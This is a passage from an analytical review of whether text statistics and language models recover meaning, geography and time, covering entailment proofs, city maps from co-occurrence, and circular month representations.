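In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much an ideal learner could gain from this kind of information. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer. To succeed, it must label each expression so that a second program, which can't ask questions, can use the labels to tell whether two expressions are equal in any context where both are valid.

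If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner always succeeds. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and labels each expression with the position of the first string equal to it. For example, "2+6" and "4+4" both get the position of "8". The labels show only which expressions are equal, so the learner's success does not contradict the claim about reference.

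The learner is no longer guaranteed to succeed when an expression's value can change with context. Merrill and colleagues describe small programs that check whether a number n is below a hidden limit M, which may be any whole number or infinity. Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, 50 and 1,000 and hears each time that n is below M. M could still be 1,001 or infinite, and if every answer is the same, no finite number of questions can show which kind of limit it is. If n is capped, the learner can succeed by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for n up to a million.

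Merrill and colleagues say their proof does not cover natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold for them. Their standard is also strict, since it allows no errors in any context. A learner who could run the programs, one value of n at a time, would fail too, so the theorem is at least as much about the limits of finite evidence as about the lack of grounding.

A later proof supports the opposite conclusion. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) begin with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. For example, there might be 400 people with one cat and 400 with two, who each say two sentences. Their only options are "I have a cat" and "I have two cats", and the owners of two cats can truthfully say either.

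| First sentence | Second sentence | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | I have a cat | 100 |
| I have two cats | I have two cats | 100 |
| I have a cat | I have two cats | 100 |
| I have a cat | I have a cat | 500 |

After "I have two cats", speakers are as likely to say "I have a cat" as to repeat themselves, and this equality indicates that the first sentence entails the second. After "I have a cat", the corresponding counts are 100 and 500, so "I have a cat" does not entail "I have two cats". Someone who knew no English could work out both results from the counts.

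Real speakers don't talk like this, so the paper proves a similar result for speakers who try to be informative and brief and gain nothing by repeating themselves. This result requires the exact probability of each text. Estimating these probabilities from raw counts would take about 10 billion sentences for texts of four words, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data, and about 10 million times as many for texts of ten words.

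Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real language models, which can estimate probabilities for sentences they have never seen. On general collections of sentence pairs, the test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The theory predicts that people avoid saying what they have already implied, so entailed sentences should be less probable, yet the models gave them higher probabilities. People do repeat themselves, for instance to explain or sum up. In the text the researchers checked, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences were entailed by the five before them, far more than the theory allows.

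So text contains information about entailment, but the researchers needed labelled examples to learn which way to read it. Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so a program could correctly label "I have two cats" as entailing "I have a cat" without having anything that connects the word "cat" to actual cats.

### Explaining why language models do so well

Harnad admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him, and offers what he calls hunches about constraints in language that could explain them. One is that definitions are circular, so a very large body of text links every word to many others. He also points to how speaking and understanding mirror each other, and how neural networks sharpen the boundaries between categories much as human perception does. He suggests that sentences in enormous numbers may come to resemble what they describe, although single words don't. He ends,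 more tentatively, with Noam Chomsky's conjecture about the laws of thought.

Harnad's most important point about place, time and size is what he calls parasitism. People who had seen and handled things wrote the training text, and the model's words depend on those people's grounding, just as the words in a dictionary depend on the grounding of its compilers. Louwerse similarly holds that perception affects wording. Both accounts allow text to contain a good deal of the world's structure, but they differ over whether a reader who has only the text gets any meaning from it. Harnad says such a reader does not, because grounding has to start from the senses.

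Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, objects to settling the matter in advance. She argues that researchers need to examine a model's internal representations, because good or bad answers don't reveal how the model produced them. In one experiment she describes, researchers edited a model's encoded knowledge to make the physicist Pierre Curie's field medicine, and its predictions about his achievements changed to match. Pavlick argues that text alone may capture the essential parts of linguistic meaning, but considers the debate still open. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, had likewise found no definitive reason why such models could never understand language.

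Pavlick's reply answers anyone who infers from the training data alone that a model can't represent how the world is arranged, but it has less force against someone who defines meaning as a connection to things outside language. The Curie experiment shows that facts inside a model depend on one another, and Harnad could accept that without changing his mind.

### Evidence for each claim

More success on text-only tasks won't settle the reference claim. Bender and Koller concede that accurate translation learned without any paired texts would seem to contradict them, but suggest that translation may not require understanding. A better test would be to have a system pick out the things its words name, as Harnad proposes, and count how many referents must be supplied from outside the text before it gets the rest right. If a handful were enough, text would be supplying most of the information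 needed to link words to things. Whether the structure of text could fix reference without any outside referents is a separate question.

Researchers can examine the experience claim by comparing learners with and without a sense, such as sighted people and people blind from birth, or models trained with and without images. Differences in how they judge colours or weights would show what text fails to convey. These comparisons can test only the part of the claim that affects behaviour, because they do not measure what seeing red feels like.

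The missing-facts claim is the easiest to test. Researchers can choose a property with known values, such as latitude, year of birth or body weight, and measure how accurately they can recover it from text for held-out items. They can also count how often writers state the property, and check whether the errors shrink as they add more text. If the errors stop shrinking while they are still large, and richer methods do no better, the text probably doesn't contain the information.

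## Recovering maps from which place names appear together

Location is a good first test of how much knowledge text contains, because the right answers are easy to look up and news reports rarely state them. A reporter covering a trial in Memphis has no reason to add that the city lies at 35 degrees north. If a program can draw a map from such reports without being given coordinates, the information must come from how writers use the place names.

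### Fifty American cities in three newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan took a random sample of 3 to 5 million words from each of three mid-1990s newspapers. For each newspaper, they used latent semantic analysis and multidimensional scaling (MDS) to plot 50 large American cities as points. They also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the same cities in an empty square representing the United States, and averaged the marks.

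They scored the results on longitude and latitude separately, then on both together. The two-dimensional correlation measures how well a drawing matches the true map after it has been shifted, turned and resized to fit as closely as possible. It is 1 if every city lands in the right place, and close to 0 if the drawing bears no relation to the map.

| Source | Longitude | Latitude | Two dimensions |
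|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Web text, direct pair counts | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average of 28 students | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The relation between text and geography is real, but these maps are too inaccurate to navigate by. Squaring the two-dimensional correlations shows that the *Wall Street Journal* map accounts for about 28 per cent of the variation in the cities' positions, and the *New York Times* map for about 8 per cent.

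The students did much better than the newspapers on each axis, yet their two-dimensional score is not significantly higher than any newspaper's. Later papers cite the two-dimensional result as evidence that text matches human performance, but the shape of the answer sheet may be a simpler explanation. The students had to fit the United States, which is much wider than it is tall, into a square. If the two-dimensional comparison resizes both axes by the same factor, it lowers the score of a map that is too tall, whereas the separate correlations for each axis ignore stretching.

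Louwerse and Zwaan saw that the newspaper format might explain their result. Articles often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville could get similar vectors just from appearing beside "Tenn." They repeated the test on a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names appeared within four or five words of each other. The correlation was 0.32, within the range of the newspapers, although the web text was about 250,000 times as large. The correlation may be weak partly because they used raw counts, without correcting for how common each name is.

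Estimates based on the *Los Angeles Times* placed western cities less accurately than those based on the two New York papers, and the pattern reversed for eastern cities. A paper's text seems to be least helpful for locating cities in its own region, perhaps because local reporters mention nearby cities for all sorts of reasons.

Cities named often in the newspapers also tended to land closer to their true positions, but this evidence is weak because some of the groups contained only five cities, and small sets line up easily. For example, ten random samples of cities from the *Wall Street Journal* map scored 0.68 on average, compared with 0.53 for all 50 cities.

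### City size from the number of mentions

The newspapers also contained information about population, which simple counting could extract. The number of times a paper named a city correlated with the city's population at 0.85 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.84 for the *New York Times* and 0.61 for the *Los Angeles Times*. The students' own guesses at the populations correlated at only 0.51.

New York City accounts for much of this. It is by far the largest city and by far the most mentioned in the two New York papers, and such extreme cases strongly affect a correlation. When New York is left out, the *New York Times* correlation, recalculated from the counts that Louwerse and Zwaan published, falls from 0.84 to about 0.40.

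How often newspapers mention a city depends more on its prominence than on its size. "Washington" appears 2,404 times in the *Los Angeles Times* sample and "Los Angeles" 948 times, although Washington had about 607,000 inhabitants and Los Angeles 3.5 million. The count for Washington includes the state as well as the capital, which the program can't distinguish. The students put the population of Las Vegas at 1.5 million on average, nearly six times the true figure. Their guesses correlated more closely with the newspapers' mentions (0.67 to 0.69) than with the real populations, so people may judge a city's size partly by how often they hear of it.

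### Chinese, Arabic and Middle-earth

*The Chinese Route Argument* (Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai, 2012) applied the same method to other languages and to text that was mostly not news. It used 165 Chinese books on history, philosophy, fiction and other subjects to map 48 Chinese cities, and the result correlated with the true map at 0.57. A map of 50 Middle Eastern cities, made from a mixed collection of Arabic text, correlated at 0.53. How often a city was mentioned again correlated with its population, at 0.47 for the Chinese cities and 0.61 for the Middle Eastern ones.

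They also ran 1,000 simulations for each region to see how high such a score can get by chance. The average correlation was 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06 or 0.07. The Chinese, Arabic and *Wall Street Journal* maps are far above that average, but the *New York Times* map, at 0.28, is only about two standard deviations above it.

The method also works for fictional places. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (Louwerse and Benesh, 2012) found that co-occurrences of place names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the longitude and latitude of cities in Tolkien's Middle-earth. Tolkien's plots may help, because his characters travel mostly on foot and reach neighbouring places in neighbouring chapters. In the same study, some people read the books and others memorised a map, and both groups then estimated where the cities were. Their estimates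 were very similar, but the text statistics predicted the readers' estimates better than the map group's, as one would expect if the readers had picked up some of the same patterns.

### Why the drawings have no north

As Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge, their method cannot tell north from south or east from west, because turning or flipping a drawing leaves its distances unchanged. MDS could produce a map with Seattle in the top right corner and Miami in the bottom left, and it would fit the distances as well as the usual map. The two-dimensional scores do not reflect this limitation, because the comparison turns the drawing to fit the true map before measuring errors.

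The limitation matters for the argument that Louwerse and colleagues base on their Chinese map. The argument's name plays on Searle's Chinese Room. They say that a reader who knows where Ürümqi is, and that certain other Chinese words name cities in China, could work out from the text alone where those cities are. They concede that the reader needs at least one grounded word and that the estimates are relative.

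Matching the drawing to a real map takes three known cities that aren't all on one line. The first fixes where the drawing sits, but the drawing can still turn around that city, grow, shrink or flip over. The second fixes the angle and the scale, but the drawing could still be a mirror image. For example, if Los Angeles and New York are in their true positions on an American map, Minneapolis could be where it belongs, north of the line between them, or the same distance south of the line, somewhere around Mississippi. The third city determines which version is correct.

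So a perfect drawing would need three anchors, meaning items whose positions come from outside the text. A drawing as rough as the Chinese one would need more, because an error in the place of one anchor would tilt the whole map. The number is still small, which supports the broader claim that a little grounding can achieve a lot. But the reader also already knows a lot, such as what a city is and what it means for two cities to be far apart.

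### Known cities as anchors

Recchia and Louwerse measured how much anchors help. They first tested whether better settings would improve the maps without anchors, using the same three newspapers and 50 cities. They kept only documents that named at least one of the cities, then varied the settings one at a time. Removing short documents helped most, raising the mean correlation across the three newspapers to 0.66. Vectors of 200 numbers also worked better than the customary 300.

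That 0.66 somewhat overstates how well the method works. They chose the best settings by checking the results against the true map, and with other minimum lengths the mean correlation was as low as 0.24. Their version of the two-dimensional comparison also lets the drawing stretch and skew, which makes a good fit easier.

Next, they pinned 49 of the 50 cities to their real coordinates and let a program place the remaining one from its cosines with the others, repeating this for each city. At the best settings the mean correlation was 0.68, hardly higher than before, but the results were more reliable, with the mean now staying between 0.63 and 0.68 whatever the minimum document length. The pinned cities also fix the compass directions and the scale, which removes the mirror-image problem.

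A further experiment used many more anchors and no word vectors at all. Recchia and Louwerse listed 1,283 American places of at least 20,000 inhabitants with known coordinates, leaving out names that several places share and names that are also ordinary words. They then located each of the 50 test cities as follows:

1. Calculate the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the test city and every known place, from the same trillion-word web collection.
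2. Take the places with the highest PMI, for example the top ten.
3. Find the city closest to all of these, and drop any that are more than 600 miles from it.
4. Average the latitudes and longitudes of the rest.

The estimates correlated with the true positions at between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the number of places used in the second step. The distance errors were smallest with ten places. Louwerse and Zwaan had obtained a correlation of only 0.32 from raw pair counts in the same collection. Because the correction for common names and the anchors had both changed, the improvement can't be credited to either one alone.

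The task had also become easier. With over a thousand anchors, a test city will often have several known places close by, and the program only has to identify them, not work out the shape of the country. The reader who meets the name Hayward among cities she already knows is in the same position, and Recchia and Louwerse present the result as proof that she could locate it. Because the method used far more text and outside information than latent semantic analysis did, they don't claim that it is better.

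### Axes from the words for directions

Anchors don't have to be places. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, got a north and an east out of word vectors by using the words for the directions themselves:

linguistic latitude = cosine(city, "North") − cosine(city, "South")

linguistic longitude = cosine(city, "East") − cosine(city, "West")

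Suppose the vector for Oslo has a cosine of 0.30 with "North" and 0.22 with "South", while Athens has 0.20 and 0.27 (invented numbers). Subtracting the South value from the North value gives Oslo a score of 0.08 and Athens −0.07, which puts Oslo further north. This is similar to ranking animals on a line from "small" to "large". Unlike an MDS drawing, these scores have a direction, so a mirror image would count as a mistake. The only outside help is the choice of four direction words and the knowledge of which one means north.

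Gatti and colleagues tested the formulas on 25 European capitals in eight languages. They used fastText, which is similar to word2vec but also uses the letter sequences inside a word. True latitude accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in linguistic latitude, and true longitude for 10 per cent of the variation in linguistic longitude. The recovered positions are rough, so their claim that text allows one to recover positions "with high confidence" is fair only if it means confidence that a relation exists. The method also can't show whether the signal comes from subtle patterns of use or from plain statements such as that Norway is in northern Europe.

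Gatti and colleagues also asked whether people's knowledge has the same distortions. When 43 Italian students chose the more northern of two Italian cities, the true difference in latitude predicted their accuracy better than the linguistic difference did. The linguistic difference was slightly better at predicting their speed, explaining 7 per cent of the variation against 5 per cent for latitude. In another experiment, 41 students saw a dot on a map of Italy and chose which of two cities it marked. They report the same pattern, but neither measure explained more than about 2 per cent of the variation in speed. These results only weakly support their suggestion that language helps form people's mental maps.

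Smaller places are harder to map from text. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *A map of words*, tried both approaches on 1,083 underground stations in Berlin, London, Madrid, Milan and Paris. Stations with more distant vectors tended to be further apart on the ground in every city except Madrid, where the trend was not significant. The direction words also gave significant results for latitude (p = 0.006) and longitude (p = 0.048).

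With this many stations, and about 128,000 pairs of them, a significance test can detect a tiny effect. Converting the published test statistics into shares of variation gives less than 1 per cent for latitude and for longitude. Anceresi and colleagues say that these maps are less accurate than those of large regions. They point out that people write about stations less often than about cities, and that many station names have other meanings. The vector for "Angel", a station in central London, mostly reflects what people write about angels. fastText also uses the letter sequences within names, which may pull the vector for West Ham, in east London, towards the word "West".

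### Whether the names have to appear together

Real text mixes several clues to location. Two nearby cities may appear in the same sentence, near the same third word, such as "Tennessee", or in a sentence that states which one is further north. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) separated some of these clues by writing the text themselves.

They made three maps of 20 imaginary cities, one with the cities scattered at random, one with clusters and one with a circle. For each map they generated 10,000 short statements, such as "A north_of B" in one version or "A near_to B" in another. In half of the collections, every pair of cities appeared equally often. In the other half, nearby pairs appeared more often than distant ones. They then built vectors or PMI scores from each collection and drew maps with MDS. Here are the correlations with the true maps for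 GloVe, one of four standard methods they tried, when the statements gave compass directions. The last column belongs to a different kind of program, a model of human memory:

| Layout | GloVe, all pairs equally often | GloVe, near pairs more often | Memory model, all pairs equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Clusters | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Circle | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

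The four standard methods produced a significant match in 23 of 24 cases when near pairs were more frequent, but in only 2 of 24, both on the clustered map, when all pairs were equally frequent. The statements gave the relation between every two cities in both conditions, so the standard methods' maps came almost entirely from how often names appeared together.

One reason is that these methods ignore word order. For every statement "A north_of B", the collection also contained "B south_of A". A program that only counts how often words occur together therefore gets the same count for A with "north_of" as for A with "south_of", wherever A is on the map.

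The memory model stores every statement separately instead of merging them into one vector per word. It compares two cities by checking how each relates to every other word in the collection. Two cities count as more alike if both are far from a third city, and less alike if one is near it and the other is far. This model recovered all the maps, with correlations between 0.83 and 1.00, whether or not near pairs were more frequent. The equal-frequency collections therefore did contain the map, but the standard methods had discarded it. Failure to find geography in static word vectors is thus weak evidence that the text lacks it.

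Avery and colleagues conclude that standard methods need city names to appear together directly, and that this explains the earlier successes with newspapers and novels. Their experiment supports the first point only for their miniature language. Its statements contain only two cities and a relation, while newspapers are full of words like "Tennessee" that can connect cities even when their names don't appear together. To find out how much direct co-occurrence and these shared words each contribute to a real map, someone would have to delete from a newspaper collection every passage that names two of the cities, then draw the map again.

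## Months, years and why closeness in the world shows in word vectors

Time is an easier test than place because it has one dimension instead of two and the names of its parts are few and very common. If word counts reflect time, they should yield a loop for months and weekdays, which repeat, and a line for years, which do not.

### The order of days, months and years

Louwerse, Raisig and colleagues (2015), in *Time after Time in Words*, used much the same method as the city maps. They counted how often each pair of names occurred within five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. They then applied multidimensional scaling (MDS) to the logarithms of the counts, using only one dimension so that all the names fell on a line. In a second version, they used vectors from latent semantic analysis, built from a different collection of text. The table gives the correlation between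 each line and the true order.

| Names | Direct counts | Latent semantic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days of the week | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 12 months | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Years 1901 to 2000 | 0.99 | 0.90 (97 of the years) |
| 8 Soviet leaders | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 37 names of US presidents | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The scores for days, months and years were high, while random orderings averaged close to zero. The direct counts did badly on the presidents, perhaps because presidents who held office more than a century apart, such as Polk and Reagan, are rarely mentioned within five words of each other. "Ford" and "Lincoln" also appear together as makes of car.

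Louwerse and colleagues wanted to explain how people know the order of events they have never experienced. Students who have never been scuba diving can list its steps in order, and they may have learned the order from language. But the study covers only names of dates and leaders, so it leaves open whether word statistics could also order the steps of a dive. In an added experiment, 40 students saw two names and decided whether both were presidents. How often the names appear together predicted how quickly the students answered, but they did not have to say which president came first.

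A single line also fit the days and months poorly. On a measure of mismatch where 0 is perfect, the days scored 0.47 and the months 0.42. Adding a second dimension cut both scores to 0.09. For the months, this dimension separated October to March from April to September. If the months lay on a perfect circle, the other dimension would then run from spring to autumn, and its correlation with calendar order would be just under 0.8. Louwerse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90, so their months probably lay on something closer to a horseshoe, with a gap between December and January.

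### Circles inside language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in the activations of language models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped the dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and looked at what each group contributed to the activations. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. GPT-2 also had a group for the years of the twentieth century.

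Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by asking questions such as what month is four months from January. Llama 3 8B, another open model, answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125. GPT-2 answered only 10 correctly, although it has the circle too. The researchers then edited the activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They moved the part that lies on the circle to the position of a different day or month, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation for the other day or month.

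The models therefore use the circle to identify the month, but they may not do the arithmetic by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 to 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The features it uses for this addition repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12.

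The space between the names on the circle doesn't seem to mean anything either. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" moves Monday's activation a little towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with clock times. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused similar shifts. Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation halfway to the next day and asked the model when a train would leave. This changed the predicted time by about a minute at most, whereas an equally large move in a direction that separates late from early changed it by one to two hours.

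Gupta and colleagues then examined about 33,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday. After they removed the effect of the preceding text, the activations fell into seven clusters. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and caution that a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. If the circle came from word counts, one would also expect seven points in the right order, because the counts cover seven names and nothing in between.

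### Why the strongest patterns are waves

Karkada and colleagues derive the circle from the counts themselves. They start from a table with a row and a column for every word, where the entry for two words is:

entry = (observed − expected) ÷ (average of observed and expected)

Here "observed" is how often the pair co-occurs, and "expected" is how often it would co-occur by chance. The entry is close to pointwise mutual information (PMI) with natural logarithms, unless the pair co-occurs far more or far less often than expected. A pair that co-occurs twice as often as expected has an entry of 0.67 and a PMI of 0.69. At 20 times the expected frequency, the entry is 1.81 and the PMI is 3.00.

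The important patterns in this table are its eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns a value to every word. If we multiply each entry in a word's row by the value of the word in that column, then add the products, we get the first word's value multiplied by a constant. This constant, the eigenvalue, is the same for every word, and its size measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. In earlier work, Karkada and others showed that programs like word2vec approximately learn the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A word's vector lists its value in each of these patterns, multiplied by the square root of the size of that pattern's eigenvalue.

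Four seasons are enough to show where the circle comes from. Suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones (invented numbers):

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Autumn | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Winter | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each entry depends only on how far apart the two seasons are, so each row is the one above it shifted by one place. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry. The table has four eigenvectors:

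| Pattern | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

We can check the cosine by multiplying each row by the pattern. Spring's row gives 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 1.4, and summer's row gives 0.2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) − 0.4 × 0 = 0. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 1.4.

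If each vector has only two numbers, it keeps the two patterns with eigenvalue 1.4. Apart from scale, spring is then at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the circle would fit the table just as well.

The same reasoning works for twelve months. Months equally far before and after July have the same matrix entry with July. If the pattern is a wave, their values add up to a fixed multiple of July's value, because cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos(b) cos(a). This is true at every distance and for every month, so any wave that fits into the year a whole number of times is an eigenvector.

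Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because they give nearby months similar values. Pairs of nearby months have high entries in the matrix, so these values reinforce each other in the sum, whereas in a fast wave they partly cancel. The strongest pair of waves is therefore the cosine and sine that complete one cycle a year, and together they put the months on a circle. The next pair completes two cycles a year and bends the circle into a saddle shape.

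In English Wikipedia, the co-occurrence values for pairs of months depended mainly on the gap between the months and fell roughly exponentially as it grew. Vectors computed from Wikipedia closely matched the predicted circle, and so did activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Karkada and colleagues also treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The vectors for the 365 dates followed the predicted curves, so vectors do fill the space between the months when the text names the dates in between.

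### Years, coordinates and states

Years don't wrap around as months do, since 1700 and 2020 are not neighbours. The strongest patterns are still waves, but the two ends of each wave don't have to meet. The first is roughly half a wave, rising from one end of the period to the other. The second is roughly a whole wave, with the middle years at one extreme and both ends at the other. Plotting one against the other gives an arch with the years in order along it. The circle of twentieth-century years in GPT-2 may be an arch of this kind with its ends close together.

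The arch also weakens one of Louwerse and colleagues' arguments that the order of the years reflects more than the fact that they are numbers. The second dimension of their drawing grouped the years into 1901–1945, 1946–1985 and 1986–2000, which look like historical periods. But any evenly spaced series would have a second dimension on which the middle differs from the ends, so this grouping need not reflect history. Karkada and colleagues found a clearer trace of history in their curve, which has kinks at the two world wars. So many Wikipedia articles discuss the wars that those years depart from the general pattern. Some of the structure in Gemma 2 2B comes from spelling instead. The model processes numbers digit by digit, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar.

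A linear probe can read a date from the vectors, even though a date increases steadily and a wave goes up and down, because a weighted sum of waves of different lengths can come close to a straight line. The slow waves give a rough position and the faster ones sharpen it. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of the best possible probe. For evenly spaced points on a cycle, this guarantees an R² of about 0.88 with the five slowest pairs of waves and about 0.94 with ten.

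With r components and D dimensions, the limit on the unexplained share of the variation shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D). Time has one dimension, so doubling the number of components halves this limit. On a map, the waves have to cover two directions, so halving the limit takes four times as many components.

A researcher with few labelled examples may not find the best probe. Karkada and colleagues fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on the others. The error on the training years fell as predicted. The error on the test years peaked sharply at 60 components, where a probe can fit its training years perfectly. Penalizing large weights removed this peak.

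The evidence for maps is weaker. US states are unevenly spaced, so the theory has no exact formula for their patterns. Karkada and colleagues assumed that the entry for two states falls exponentially with the distance between their centres, chose the constants by eye, and computed the patterns for the 48 contiguous states numerically. The strongest computed patterns varied slowly across the country, as did those in Wikipedia word vectors and in two neural models. The researchers judged the match by comparing coloured maps and did not calculate a score. They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it mostly picked out states with two-part names, such as New York and West Virginia.

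### Dating whole texts

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for information about time in text embeddings, the vectors a neural model computes for whole texts. They ranked texts along an axis from a few early texts to a few late ones, much as one ranks animals between "small" and "large". Unlike the animal ranking, this method requires researchers to know the dates of the texts that define the axis.

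They tried this on US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, using three early and three late speeches to define the axis. They scored the ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. One embedding model scored 0.79, meaning about nine in ten pairs were in the right order, and another scored 0.59, or about eight in ten. The first model did better on Republican presidents than on Democratic ones (0.87 against 0.71), while the second did better on Democratic ones (0.80 against 0.72), so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

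The method also worked on daily news from May 2020 to October 2025, but it could reliably order only days that fell between those used to define the axis. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects changing topics within a period rather than a general scale of time. A curved timeline might cause the same failure, because a straight axis that fits one part of the curve points the wrong way further along.

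They also tried to date books from their titles and report, without giving figures, that adding the author's name helped. Part of what looks like knowledge of a text's date may therefore be knowledge of when its author lived. In preliminary checks, though, some order remained after they masked years, events and people's names.

### Removing the months' co-occurrences

Avery and colleagues concluded that standard methods need direct co-occurrence to rebuild a map. Karkada and colleagues tested whether the same is true of months. In their Wikipedia table of 25,000 words, they set the entry for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors nearly matched the erased entries.

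Other words had preserved the order. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. An example with the four seasons shows how such words can restore a circle. In this example, all the entries among the seasons are zero, and we add two words, again with invented numbers. "Ski" has an entry of 0.6 with winter, −0.6 with summer and 0 with the other two seasons. "Blossom" has 0.6 with spring, −0.6 with autumn and 0 with the rest. Each of the two words has an entry of 1 with itself and 0 with the other.

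The two strongest patterns in this table both have an eigenvalue of about 1.5. One gives opposite values to winter and summer, and the other to spring and autumn. Vectors made from these two patterns put the seasons back on a circle. The dot product of the winter and summer vectors is now −0.18, although their entry in the table is zero.

This works only because the vectors are short. In the simplest version of the theory, vectors as long as the vocabulary would reproduce the altered table exactly, including its zeros. Short vectors keep only the strongest patterns, and many seasonal words contribute to those. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of such words, so altering 144 entries out of 625 million hardly affects them. This is another example of Landauer and Dumais's point that weak constraints add up.

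Karkada and colleagues repeated the test with a table of only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, and the months again formed a circle. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order. They chose the seasonal words by comparing word vectors with those of the months, so this smaller test shows only that ten well-chosen words contain enough information to recover the circle. The test on the full vocabulary didn't depend on such a choice.

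The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment changed only the co-occurrence table, not the text. A sentence such as "The resort opens from December to March" still added to the counts for "resort" with "December" and "resort" with "March". Deleting such sentences would be a stricter test.

The small vocabulary in Avery and colleagues' experiment probably accounts for the different result. Their artificial text had at most 24 different words and no equivalent of "ski", which appears mainly with the cities of one region. When they made all pairs of cities equally frequent, they removed almost everything in the counts that varied with location. Two of their methods also gave each word a vector of 50 or 300 numbers, more than the number of words in the vocabulary, so the vectors were too long to fill in anything missing from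 the counts.

Standard methods therefore need counts that vary with position, but in natural text other words can supply them. "Tennessee" or the name of a river might supply them for real cities, as "ski" does for months. Karkada and colleagues expect the same argument to work for geography, but they erased entries only for months.

### Where the theory falls short

"May" doesn't fit on the circle because it is also a common verb. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the circle's plane from word vectors. Louwerse and colleagues had run into the same problem with latent semantic analysis, where the second dimension of their drawing separated May from the other eleven months.

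When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of the months, May was out of place on the circle of months in every layer. When they used the prompt "The month of the year is May", May moved towards its place from layer to layer. A theory of pair counts can't explain how context corrects the position.

The main proofs also assume that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that a weaker assumption gives the same shapes. In practice, the theory predicts the patterns' shapes and relative strengths well, but usually not their absolute size.

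The evidence that pair counts produce the circle in language models is indirect. Gemma's representations of the months resemble vectors computed from pair counts, but the model could also have learned the order from lists of months or from sentences stating that March follows February. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the text a model is trained on. Pair counts also can't fully explain how a model answers calendar questions. They ignore word order, so a circle computed from them doesn't show which direction is forward in time. A model must have learned the direction from something else to answer that four months after January is May and not September.

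## Size, weight and colour: what writers state and what they leave out

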